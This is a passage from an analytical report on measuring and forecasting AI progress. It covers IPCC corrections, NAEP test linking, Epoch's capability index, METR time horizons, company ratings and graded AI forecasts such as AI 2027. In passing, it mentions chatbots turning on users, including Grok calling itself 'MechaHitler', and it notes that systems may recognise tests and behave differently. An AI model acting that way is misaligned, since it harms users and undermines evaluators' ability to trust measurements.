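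The glacier error became a public scandal only in early 2010, almost three years after publication. The IPCC responded slowly, partly because it took its major decisions at annual meetings and nobody had clear authority to act between them. The main findings on human-caused warming didn't depend on the glacier claim, but polls in the United States and Britain showed falling trust in climate science. Leaked emails between climate scientists had caused a separate controversy shortly before, so the error may explain only part of that decline.

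### High confidence in vague claims

The IPCC's rules for describing uncertainty should have made its claims easier to check, but the InterAcademy Council found that each working group applied them differently in 2007. Working Group I mostly used the likelihood scale, with terms such as "very likely". Working Group II mostly used a confidence scale, on which "high confidence" means about an eight in ten chance of being right. Working Group III described only how much evidence there was and how much experts agreed.

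Working Group I added categories to the likelihood scale, and some overlapped, so an event with a 55% probability was both "more likely than not" and "about as likely as not".

Working Group II's wording did more damage. Its summary gave "very high confidence" to the claim that nearly all European regions would be negatively affected by "some future impacts" of climate change, which is hard to imagine disproving. It also claimed, with high confidence, that harvests from rain-fed farming in some African countries "could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020". Although this claim has a date and a number, as a proper forecast would, "could" and "up to" make it compatible with a fall of 50%, a fall of 1% or no fall at all. The evidence for it was also thin.

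A reviewer who scored such claims would find nearly all of them correct, and might even conclude that their stated confidence was too low. The InterAcademy Council recommended giving probabilities only for well-defined outcomes supported by enough evidence. It also recommended printing the numbers alongside the words for likelihood, which the experiments on readers of IPCC reports support.

The IPCC's best-known risk chart, the "burning embers", was also difficult to compare across editions. It first appeared in the 2001 report as a set of bars that turn from white through yellow to red as temperatures rise and risks grow. The 2007 report left the chart out, and some of the scientists involved published an update in a journal two years later. When the chart returned in 2014, it had a new colour, purple, for very high risk. Readers comparing the 2001 and 2014 versions can't tell from the charts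 alone how much of the change in colours came from new evidence and how much from the new scale or the different experts who judged the risks.

### A correction procedure that excludes failed forecasts

The IPCC's leadership discussed a procedure for correcting errors in May 2010, according to a draft that the IPCC (2010) prepared for its October meeting. The protocol that the IPCC (2011) adopted the following May, and amended in 2013, works like this:

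1. Anyone can report a suspected error to the IPCC's secretariat, which logs it and passes it to the current leaders of the relevant working group.
2. Those leaders decide whether to act, and consult the authors of the chapter if they think action is needed or can't agree.
3. If the authors accept the error, they write a correction. If they don't, a small review group has two months to judge the dispute.
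4. If that fails to produce agreement, the IPCC's chair appoints at least three outside experts, who played no leading part in either the old assessment or the current one.
5. If the parties still disagree, the IPCC publishes a "Contested Erratum", which tells readers about the claimed error and leaves the matter to a later assessment.

The last step is sensible because readers learn that a claim is in dispute even if its authors never agree to change it. The protocol also prevents authors from being the only judges of complaints about their own work. But the log of complaints is internal, so outsiders can't count how many the IPCC has rejected or see how long each one took to resolve.

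The IPCC can correct simple mistakes quickly. In November 2013 it issued six corrections to a summary it had approved in September, mostly small changes to figures for past emissions. A dispute can take much longer, because the time limits for appointing the two review groups and hearing back from them add up to eight months, before anyone drafts or approves the correction.

The protocol covers only errors that the authors could have avoided with the information they had. It excludes new evidence and new interpretations, and an IPCC fact sheet revised in January 2024 keeps the same limits (IPCC, 2024). These limits make sense for a list of corrections, because otherwise every new paper could reopen an old report. The protocol covers the glacier claim. It covers the sea-level projection that turned out too low only if its authors made an avoidable mistake of fact. It doesn't cover a range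 that left out faster-moving ice for reasons its authors explained.

The IPCC's protocol does not require anyone to check whether the panel's projections came true. Hausfather and colleagues checked the temperature projections on their own initiative, without dedicated funding, almost 30 years after the first report. The UK's budget office is legally required to review its forecasts every year. An AI assessment that copied only the IPCC's protocol would have a process for correcting misprints but no requirement to check its forecasts.

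### Where the comparison with AI fails

Climate scientists can separate a wrong assumption from a wrong model because they have a physical theory. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, regardless of who emits it or when. Doubling computing power has no fixed effect on what an AI system can do, because developers keep changing how they train and use their systems. The effect on harm is even less certain, since it also depends on what criminals attempt and how well defenders respond. Assessors can still rerun an old AI forecast with the real inputs, but they will have less reason to trust the result.

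The climate correction also works best when inputs change slowly and the modellers' assumptions about them were roughly right. In most of the 17 projections, forcing grew at a rate within a factor of 1.3 of the real rate. The method failed for Hansen's Scenario C, which assumed that forcing would stop growing after 2000. By this method, the model was inconsistent with observations under Scenario C, although the same model was consistent with them under Scenarios A and B. AI forecasts can easily be further off about their inputs than these projections were.

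Because the climate changes slowly, scientists have time to build on old methods, but they also wait longer to score their projections. Hausfather and colleagues left the 2007 IPCC report out of their main analysis because ten years of data was too little to separate warming from natural variation. By the time they could score the older models, nobody used them any more. AI assessors can check their claims within months, but the systems they wrote about may be out of use by then. If a claim about AI agents is disputed for eight months, people may well lose interest in those agents before the dispute is settled.

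Climate scientists also have several temperature records, each covering many decades, from groups that measure much the same thing. But the old models calculated air temperature everywhere, while the records use water temperature over the oceans. This difference alone makes the models' warming look about 7% too high. Researchers could estimate its effect because they can still compare the two quantities. When the makers of an AI assessment drop a test that has become too easy, they may no longer have the data for such a comparison.

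## Keeping measures comparable when the tests change

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American schoolchildren since 1969. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues found in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (1988) that reading scores fell sharply between 1984 and 1986 among 9- and 17-year-olds but rose slightly among 13-year-olds. It is hard to think of anything that would harm reading at 9 and 17 within two years but not at 13. Rothman reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (1988) that this was apparently the first such anomaly in the programme's history and delayed the results by at least four months.

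NAEP's staff had made many changes to the assessment between 1984 and 1986. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists a new definition of age groups and a move from testing at three points in the school year to a single period in spring. The 1986 assessment also covered four subjects, so children saw the reading questions in different booklets, in a different order and with different time limits. The staff had still expected the scores to be comparable because many of the questions were the same as in 1984.

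Most members of an expert panel blamed the declines on the changes in the test's design and administration (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*). One member, the Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall, objected that the declines were real. The existing data couldn't settle the argument, because the children and the test had changed at the same time.

NAEP therefore tested children again in 1988 to find out whether the drop was real (Education Week, 1990). The statisticians Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick led the analysis, published as *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). One random group of children took the test with the 1984 booklets and timing, and another took the 1986 version. Because the groups were random and took the test in the same year, any difference beyond chance had to come from the test itself. The 1986 version produced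 lower scores, and the difference explained much of the supposed decline. NAEP's long-term reading trend now leaves out 1986.

Beaton drew a rule from this that test-makers still repeat: to measure change, do not change the measure. The staff had looked for a fault only because the result was so implausible. If the new booklets had produced a small rise, officials might well have published it as good news.

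NAEP later ran two assessments side by side. One repeats old questions to measure trends, and the other tests what schools currently teach. *NAEP 1994 Trends in Academic Progress* (Campbell, 1996) warns that readers can't directly compare results from the two. Running both is also expensive, since the 1994 trend assessment alone tested about 31,000 students.

Assessors of AI can't follow Beaton's rule for long. Children's reading changes slowly enough for old questions to stay useful for decades, but AI systems can become too capable for a test within a year or two. Assessors then have to replace the test and work out how the old and new scores relate.

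### Putting two tests on one scale

*Linking* means putting results from an old and a new test on one scale, using test-takers or questions common to both. Suppose three AI systems take both tests:

| System | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 110 |
| B | 20 | 135 |
| C | 30 | 160 |

Every 10 points on the old test correspond to 25 on the new one, so the slope is 2.5. System A's scores give the constant, 110 − 2.5 × 10 = 85. The link is therefore

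new = 2.5 × old + 85.

System D then takes only the new test and scores 185. On the old scale this is (185 − 85)/2.5 = 40, ten points better than C.

If A, B and C had never taken the new test, an assessor would know only that last year's best score was 30 and this year's is 185. D might be much better than C, or the new test might give more points for the same ability. No calculation could separate these explanations without something common to both tests.

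A link can be wrong even when the tests overlap. Suppose C had been unlucky and scored 150 on the new test instead of 160. The best-fitting line would then put D at about 47 on the old scale, so a ten-point error in C's score moves D by seven points. D also scored above all three shared systems, so the estimate of 40 assumes that the line stays straight beyond their range. New systems are usually better than old ones, so AI assessors face this second problem almost every time.

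The testing conditions have to match as well. NAEP used some of the same questions in 1984 and 1986 and still got a false decline, because children did worse on those questions when they were in different booklets. An AI system can likewise get a different score on the same question if the testers change its instructions, its tools or the time it has to work.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

A straight line can't describe percentage scores for long, because they stop at 100%. The research group Epoch AI uses an S-shaped curve for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of AI benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it:

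expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Here *C* is the system's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise with capability. A system whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Educational testers developed such formulas, called item response theory, to compare students who took different exams.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. When a system's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. AI would therefore seem to be improving much faster to someone who followed only ARC-AGI than to someone who followed only WeirdML.

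The same formula shows how *saturation* distorts a trend. A rise in capability from 160 to 170 is as large as the rise from 140 to 150, but it would lift the expected ARC-AGI score only from about 96% to 99%. A chart of ARC-AGI scores would therefore show progress almost stopping. The chairs of the AI Index were warning about this problem. An editor who keeps printing the old chart for continuity will mislead readers about as badly as one who switches tests without linking the old one to the new.

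Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes beforehand, so a computer looks for the values that together best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two systems that never took the same benchmark can still be compared through other systems. If X and Y share one benchmark, and Y and Z share another, X can be compared with Z through Y. A system with only one or two results provides a weak link, and Ho and colleagues left out systems with three or fewer.

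Even a complete set of scores wouldn't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025.

A system's value on the index can change even if nobody tests it again. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that each update fits all the values together, so new results for one system can shift the others slightly. This makes sense, because evidence that a benchmark was easier than it seemed is relevant to every system tested on it. But an assessment that copies last year's value from its previous edition and takes this year's from the website mixes two versions of the scale. Its editors need to take the whole series from a single version and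 keep a dated copy.

The index also has a margin of error. One version of Epoch AI's list puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 (range about 159 to 166) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (range about 159 to 165). These ranges overlap almost entirely, so a headline saying that one model had overtaken the other would have little support.

### One number for many abilities

The index treats capability as one quantity, which is a convenient simplification. It is reasonable because systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

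Different companies' AI systems have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than expected from its overall capability, while several Claude models did worse than expected on a benchmark that uses images. If an index gradually replaced image tests with coding tests, Anthropic's systems would appear to improve relative to others even if no system had changed. Linking the old and new tests can't prevent this, because linking works only if they measure much the same thing.

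The link is also weakest for the newest and hardest benchmarks, which matter most for the current edition. Few systems do well on them at first, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, where they are little help in estimating a benchmark's exact difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulations where progress doubled in speed, it usually detected this within two or three months. But in simulations with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. That seems right, because an assessment that reported every such signal as a finding would soon have to withdraw several.

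### Benchmarks with broken questions

The 2026 AI Index reported that between 2% and 42% of the questions in each benchmark were invalid. An invalid question may, for example, have a wrong official answer or leave out information that the solver needs. Such errors matter for trends because someone may eventually fix them, which would change the test.

Suppose 43% of a benchmark's questions are broken and no system gets credit for them. The highest possible score is then 57%, and a system that solves 70% of the sound questions scores about 40%. If the makers repair the benchmark, the same system should score about 70%. A reader who doesn't know about the repair will see a jump of about 30 points.

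Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes a correction for errors in a test. The first version of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in its main part and 40% in its hardest part. Epoch AI rescales the old scores so that the best achievable result counts as 100%. If a system has taken both the old and the repaired version, only the score from the repaired version enters the index.

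The correction works only if systems fail every invalid question, and they sometimes get them right by the official answer key. The benchmark with 42% invalid questions was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, yet OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92% on it in 2023. Rescaling that score by the same method would give an impossible 159%. GPT-4 must have matched the official answer to many of the invalid questions, either because it could guess what the question-writer meant or because it had seen the answers in training.

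A safer method is to remove the broken questions and rescore every system's old answers, but this works only if the answers were kept. Ho and colleagues had to use average scores because many benchmarks have no public results for individual questions. Results can also become less valid when systems recognise a test and behave differently than they would in ordinary use.

### How METR's time horizons changed

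METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of tasks in human working time, which readers can grasp more easily than a score of 150. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
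2. An AI system attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the system's success rate to the length of the task for humans.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the system's 50% *time horizon*.

A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the system works for two hours or has an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

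METR's chart of these horizons has become very influential. The team behind the scenario *AI 2027* called the measure the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The first version, from March 2025, used 170 tasks and showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. But only 14 of them would take a person eight hours or more, so by the end of the year METR was running out of tasks that the best systems couldn't do.

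METR (2026) released version 1.1 in January. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228, of which 31 were at least eight hours long. It then estimated new horizons for 14 of the 33 systems in the first version. These are some of the results, in minutes:

| System | First version | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
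| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new values lie within the old margins of error, which were very wide. But the values fell for old systems and rose for new ones, which matters more for the trend. In the first version, GPT-5's horizon was about 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 GPT-4. In version 1.1 it was about 59 times as long, although neither system had changed.

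The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises yearly growth from nearly fivefold to nearly sevenfold. A post titled *METR Time Horizons* treated the faster progress as the most relevant news in the update. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. The new doubling time falls within the old margin of error, but that margin allows for a completely different set of tasks, and the two sets overlapped heavily. METR considers the new set better, and enough so to justify the change in what it measures. The choice of starting year matters even more, since version 1.1 gives a doubling time of only 89 days for progress since 2024.

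The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is less reassuring than it looks because both trends use the same old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR didn't retest those systems because doing so would have required significant changes to the software that connects a system to its tools. Other systems were no longer publicly available, though METR had tested two of them on the new tasks before their developers withdrew them. Assessors who wait until a new test is finished before planning which systems to run on both tests may find that the ones they need are no longer available.

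METR had also changed the software it used to run the tests. To separate the effect of this change from that of the new tasks, it ran five systems on the old tasks with both the old and new software, much as NAEP had given both versions of its reading test in the same year. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Three systems showed only small differences on the new tasks. METR could therefore attribute most of the revisions to the tasks and to chance.

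### A correction, and tasks that ran out

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The old calculation included a penalty that made them slightly too shallow, which tended to shorten the horizons of weak systems and lengthen those of strong ones. METR (2026) reported that the correction reduced the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. It also published the old and corrected formulas and recorded the change in a dated log on its website, so readers of an older report can find out why the numbers no longer match.

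By then the best systems were near the limit of what the tasks could measure, where results depend heavily on small decisions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced it to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the system had done very well on a few of them. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the system on those tasks.

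In another check, METR counted Opus 4.6 as having succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and surprisingly, its horizon fell to nine hours. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Counting those failures as successes made the curve steeper and the horizon shorter. Other reasonable curves gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

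The human times add further uncertainty, because METR had measured them for only five of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than labeled, since the highest values in noisy data tend to be too high, and this would exaggerate the horizons of the strongest systems. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

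The next update came in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added tasks that it expected to take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Comparing a horizon from the new set with Opus 4.6's 12 hours would mix two sets of tasks, so a fair comparison requires measuring both systems on the same set.

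The update also included work that is harder to score. Newsroom America reports that AI systems designed new tests for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful, and that the systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Adding such tasks to the old average could make progress appear to slow. Reporting them separately keeps the old trend intact and shows readers where it doesn't apply.

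### Is the trend more reliable than the numbers?

The doubling time seems more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who failed the tasks raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

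If METR's estimates made every task look twice as long as it was, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would be wrong if the percentage error grew with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one source of such an error, that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. Version 1.1 changed the tasks and shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, so the trend is less robust to a change of tasks than to errors in timing people.

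Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading systems passed through the two-to-30-minute range after GPT-4, so part of the rapid growth in time horizons since 2023 may come from measuring difficulty in human time.

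Agreement with the Epoch index is only partly reassuring. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons. But METR's horizons are now among the 59 benchmarks that Epoch AI uses for its index, so if the two series agree in future, an assessment shouldn't count them as two independent pieces of evidence.

### Company ratings with changing rules

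Ratings of AI companies raise the same problem in a simpler form. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their large AI models, such as the sources of their training data. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 41 in December 2025. The companies seem to have become more open and then more secretive again.

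The first two editions used the same 100 indicators but collected the evidence differently. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the average company disclosed information on 16.6 indicators that it hadn't previously made public. Much of the 21-point rise therefore came from the new procedure. The public still gained information, but the rise doesn't show that companies had become more open on their own initiative.

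The 2025 edition changed the indicators, adding some on how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the list of companies, all scoring 32 or below, and several organisations that had done well in 2024 dropped out. The overall average fell by 17 points, but the average for the nine companies in both editions fell only from about 55 to 49. The change in the list therefore accounts for roughly 11 of the 17 points.

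The other six points could come from the new indicators, from changes in what the companies disclosed, or from both. Some individual scores changed a lot, with IBM rising from 64 to 95 and Meta falling from 60 to 31. The researchers could find out how much the new indicators contributed by rescoring the 2024 evidence with the 2025 indicators, wherever the old evidence covers them.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index depends more on judgment. A panel of outside experts grades each company in six areas after reading evidence about it. The evidence covered 42 indicators in December 2024, 33 in July 2025 and 35 in December 2025, and the panel's members also changed. Over the three editions, OpenAI's overall grade rose from D+ to C and then to C+, while Anthropic's rose from C to C+ and stayed there.

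Both companies faced the same changes in the rules, so the narrowing gap between them is better evidence than OpenAI's rise alone. The gap could still mislead if the institute dropped indicators on which OpenAI had done badly. The institute could test for this by asking a new panel to grade some of the 2024 evidence without seeing the old grades. If the new panel gave OpenAI's 2024 evidence a C, the rise from D+ to C would be due more to changes in the graders and the rules than to changes at the company.

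## AI forecasts that have been scored

Few forecasts about AI are ever scored. Those that are come mostly from authors who score their own predictions or from research groups that survey many experts. These forecasters' track records are much shorter than those of energy agencies or climate modellers.

### The State of AI Report's scorecard

Each edition of Benaich's yearly State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. The State of AI Report (2026) requires each prediction to have a named event, a threshold and a deadline. It grades each one as a hit, a partial or a miss and gives a one-line reason. A partial is a prediction that was roughly right but failed a condition, as when the right event happened at the wrong size.

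| Edition | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hits only | Half credit for partials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
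| All | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

Only two of the ten predictions for 2025 were full hits, but ten predictions are too few to show that accuracy collapsed. If every prediction had a 48% chance of being a hit, a year with two or fewer hits out of ten would occur about 7% of the time, and the chance of at least one such year over eight years would be nearly even. The 2025 score also depends heavily on how partial hits are counted. It is 20% if they get no credit, 45% with half credit and 70% with full credit.

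The forecasters also sorted their predictions from 2018 to 2024 by topic. With half credit, they scored 75% on industry, 67% on policy, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% on both investment and geopolitics. They conclude that they were better at predicting technology and the people who build it than dealmakers and governments. The investment score fits that conclusion, though it is based on only four predictions. The policy score fits less well, since it is slightly higher than the research score.

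Their main explanation for the misses is timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. They have kept the grade, because a one-year forecast has to come true within a year. This is a good way to handle forecasts that were right but early, since readers still get the explanation.

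They also expected investment in humanoid robots to tail off, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. They sometimes picked the right trend but the wrong company, as when they expected Apple's research to drive the growth of AI that runs on personal devices.

The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) scores some predictions generously. It gives a reason for every verdict, so anyone can check them. One prediction from 2021 was that small image-recognition models would match the best accuracy of the time, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The report counted it as a hit because of a model that reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, which meets neither condition. Another hit was a prediction that a large AI company "acquires or builds" a business making chips for running AI models. According to a note beside it,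 the 2024 edition had broadened the wording, although the report's rules forbid editing a prediction after publication.

Some predictions are also graded too soon. The 2026 edition, published on 8 October, gave a "partial" grade to the prediction that opposition to data centres would sway some of the US elections that November, and noted that the effect on the results was still unknown. A grade given a month later could have been based on the election results.

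None of these predictions has a probability, so nobody can test the authors' calibration. With the partials counted as misses, 33 of the 69 predictions were hits, a rate of 48%. If the authors had privately given every prediction a 50% chance, that would be almost exactly what they expected, and their Brier score would be 0.25. If they had given each one 80%, they would have been seriously overconfident, with a score of 0.35. If they had given each one 30%, they would have been too cautious.

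The hit rate also can't show skill, because it has no baseline. The forecasters object to comparing it with a coin flip, since most of their predictions are about unusual events. But among the hits from 2024, NVIDIA's challengers failing to dent its market position was presumably much likelier than an AI-written paper getting into a major conference or workshop. Readers can now vote on the open predictions on the website. Publishing those votes with their dates would provide a rough baseline for the next round.

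One of the nine open predictions reads, in full, "AGI 2027." AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term with many competing definitions. The prediction includes none of them, so the votes won't help score it.

### How fast was AI 2027?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years, with many figures that readers could check. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the leading company and then speeds up AI research, and superintelligence arrives within about a year. In February 2026, two of the five authors graded the scenario's first year.

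Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, asked how fast reality was moving compared with the story. They expressed the answer as a *pace multiplier*, which is 1 if reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. For an event, one way to calculate it is to divide the time the scenario allowed by the time reality took. AI 2027 had the leading company's valuation reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI's valuation was $500 billion in October, about six months after publication, which gives 2/6, or 0.33. For a test score, one can divide the actual gain by the predicted gain. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached 74.5%, which gives 2.5/13, or about 0.19. (These two sums are illustrations, not the published grades.)

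Lifland and Kokotajlo had 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing power. The mean across all 15 was 75% and the median was 84%. They preferred to average within each category and then across categories, which gave 58–66%, and settled on roughly 65% as the headline figure.

The same results can give both answers. Suppose the seven predictions about computing power were exactly on pace, at 1.0, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, were all at 0.5. The average over the 15 predictions is (7 × 1.0 + 8 × 0.5)/15, or 73%. The average over the five categories is (1.0 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 60%, because computing power counts for a fifth of the total rather than almost half.

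They sensibly reason that seven predictions about computing power shouldn't dominate the average, because they are mostly uncertain about what a given amount of that power can achieve. But the choice changes the projected dates considerably. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it placed in 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 84%, they would fall between about mid-2027 and mid-2028. An assessment that grades itself this way should publish the weights along with the forecasts, so that nobody can suspect the graders of choosing the average they liked.

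One of the 15 results depended on a mistake in a graph. The graph showed how AI systems' time horizons at an 80% success rate would grow if the scenario came true, but the published curve didn't match the model behind it. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve predicted and 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the model predicted.

The two figures are useful to different people. The modellers need the 1.04 because it means this part of the model was about right. Readers who had planned around the graph had taken its curve as the forecast, so they needed to know that it was too fast. A record of errors should therefore score the published version and give the corrected figure as the explanation.

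Even a perfectly accurate multiplier wouldn't show how wrong Kokotajlo and colleagues had been. In a note added to the scenario in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. They therefore expected progress to be slower than in the scenario, but readers can't tell from the multiplier whether they expected 65% of the scenario's pace.

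Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace, but some were easy. They acknowledge that the passage on how companies train AI systems to follow a written specification was already true when they wrote it. Other predictions were hard to resolve. The scenario predicted that 2025 would bring no public incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots turned on their users, and a footnote excluded behaviour that users had encouraged. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The incident was partly the users' doing and partly the chatbot's own, so the footnote didn't settle whether it counted against the prediction.

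In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to their post, raising the estimate from 65% to about 75%. The following month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70–90%. AI progress may have sped up, but the graders had also changed the list of predictions they graded. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the very slow result on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 computing-power predictions, most of which had been on pace. They disclosed these changes, but a reader would need both lists graded on the same date to see how much of the increase came from faster progress.

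### The sharp revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, also publishes its current forecasts every few months. One milestone it forecasts is the *Automated Coder*, an AI system that the leading company would keep using for coding even if the alternative were laying off its human software engineers. The early dates in the table come from the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the August dates come from Lifland and colleagues.

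| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August the group forecast this milestone in three ways, based on time horizons, how much AI speeds up coding, and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which the group took as a somewhat encouraging sign that its forecasts were robust.

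Less than three months later, they sharply revised their forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected a more demanding milestone, AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected this milestone soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

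The biggest reason was a METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

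A well-calibrated forecaster gets a surprise of this size one time in 25, so it could have been bad luck. The forecasters treated it as a sign that the model was wrong and looked for the cause, but reached no firm conclusion. They could do this because the August model was public and gave a probability for the quantity that METR later estimated. With a vaguer forecast, they could have convinced themselves that they had predicted the result.

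Others doubt that the METR study justifies such a large revision. Tadepalli had at first largely confirmed METR's findings, but in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he argues that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which could explain much of the acceleration. He also distrusts the staff polls that he and others had used to show that AI could account for all of it. In those polls, Anthropic's researchers said that AI made them up to 12 times faster. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI models. A survey at OpenAI implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

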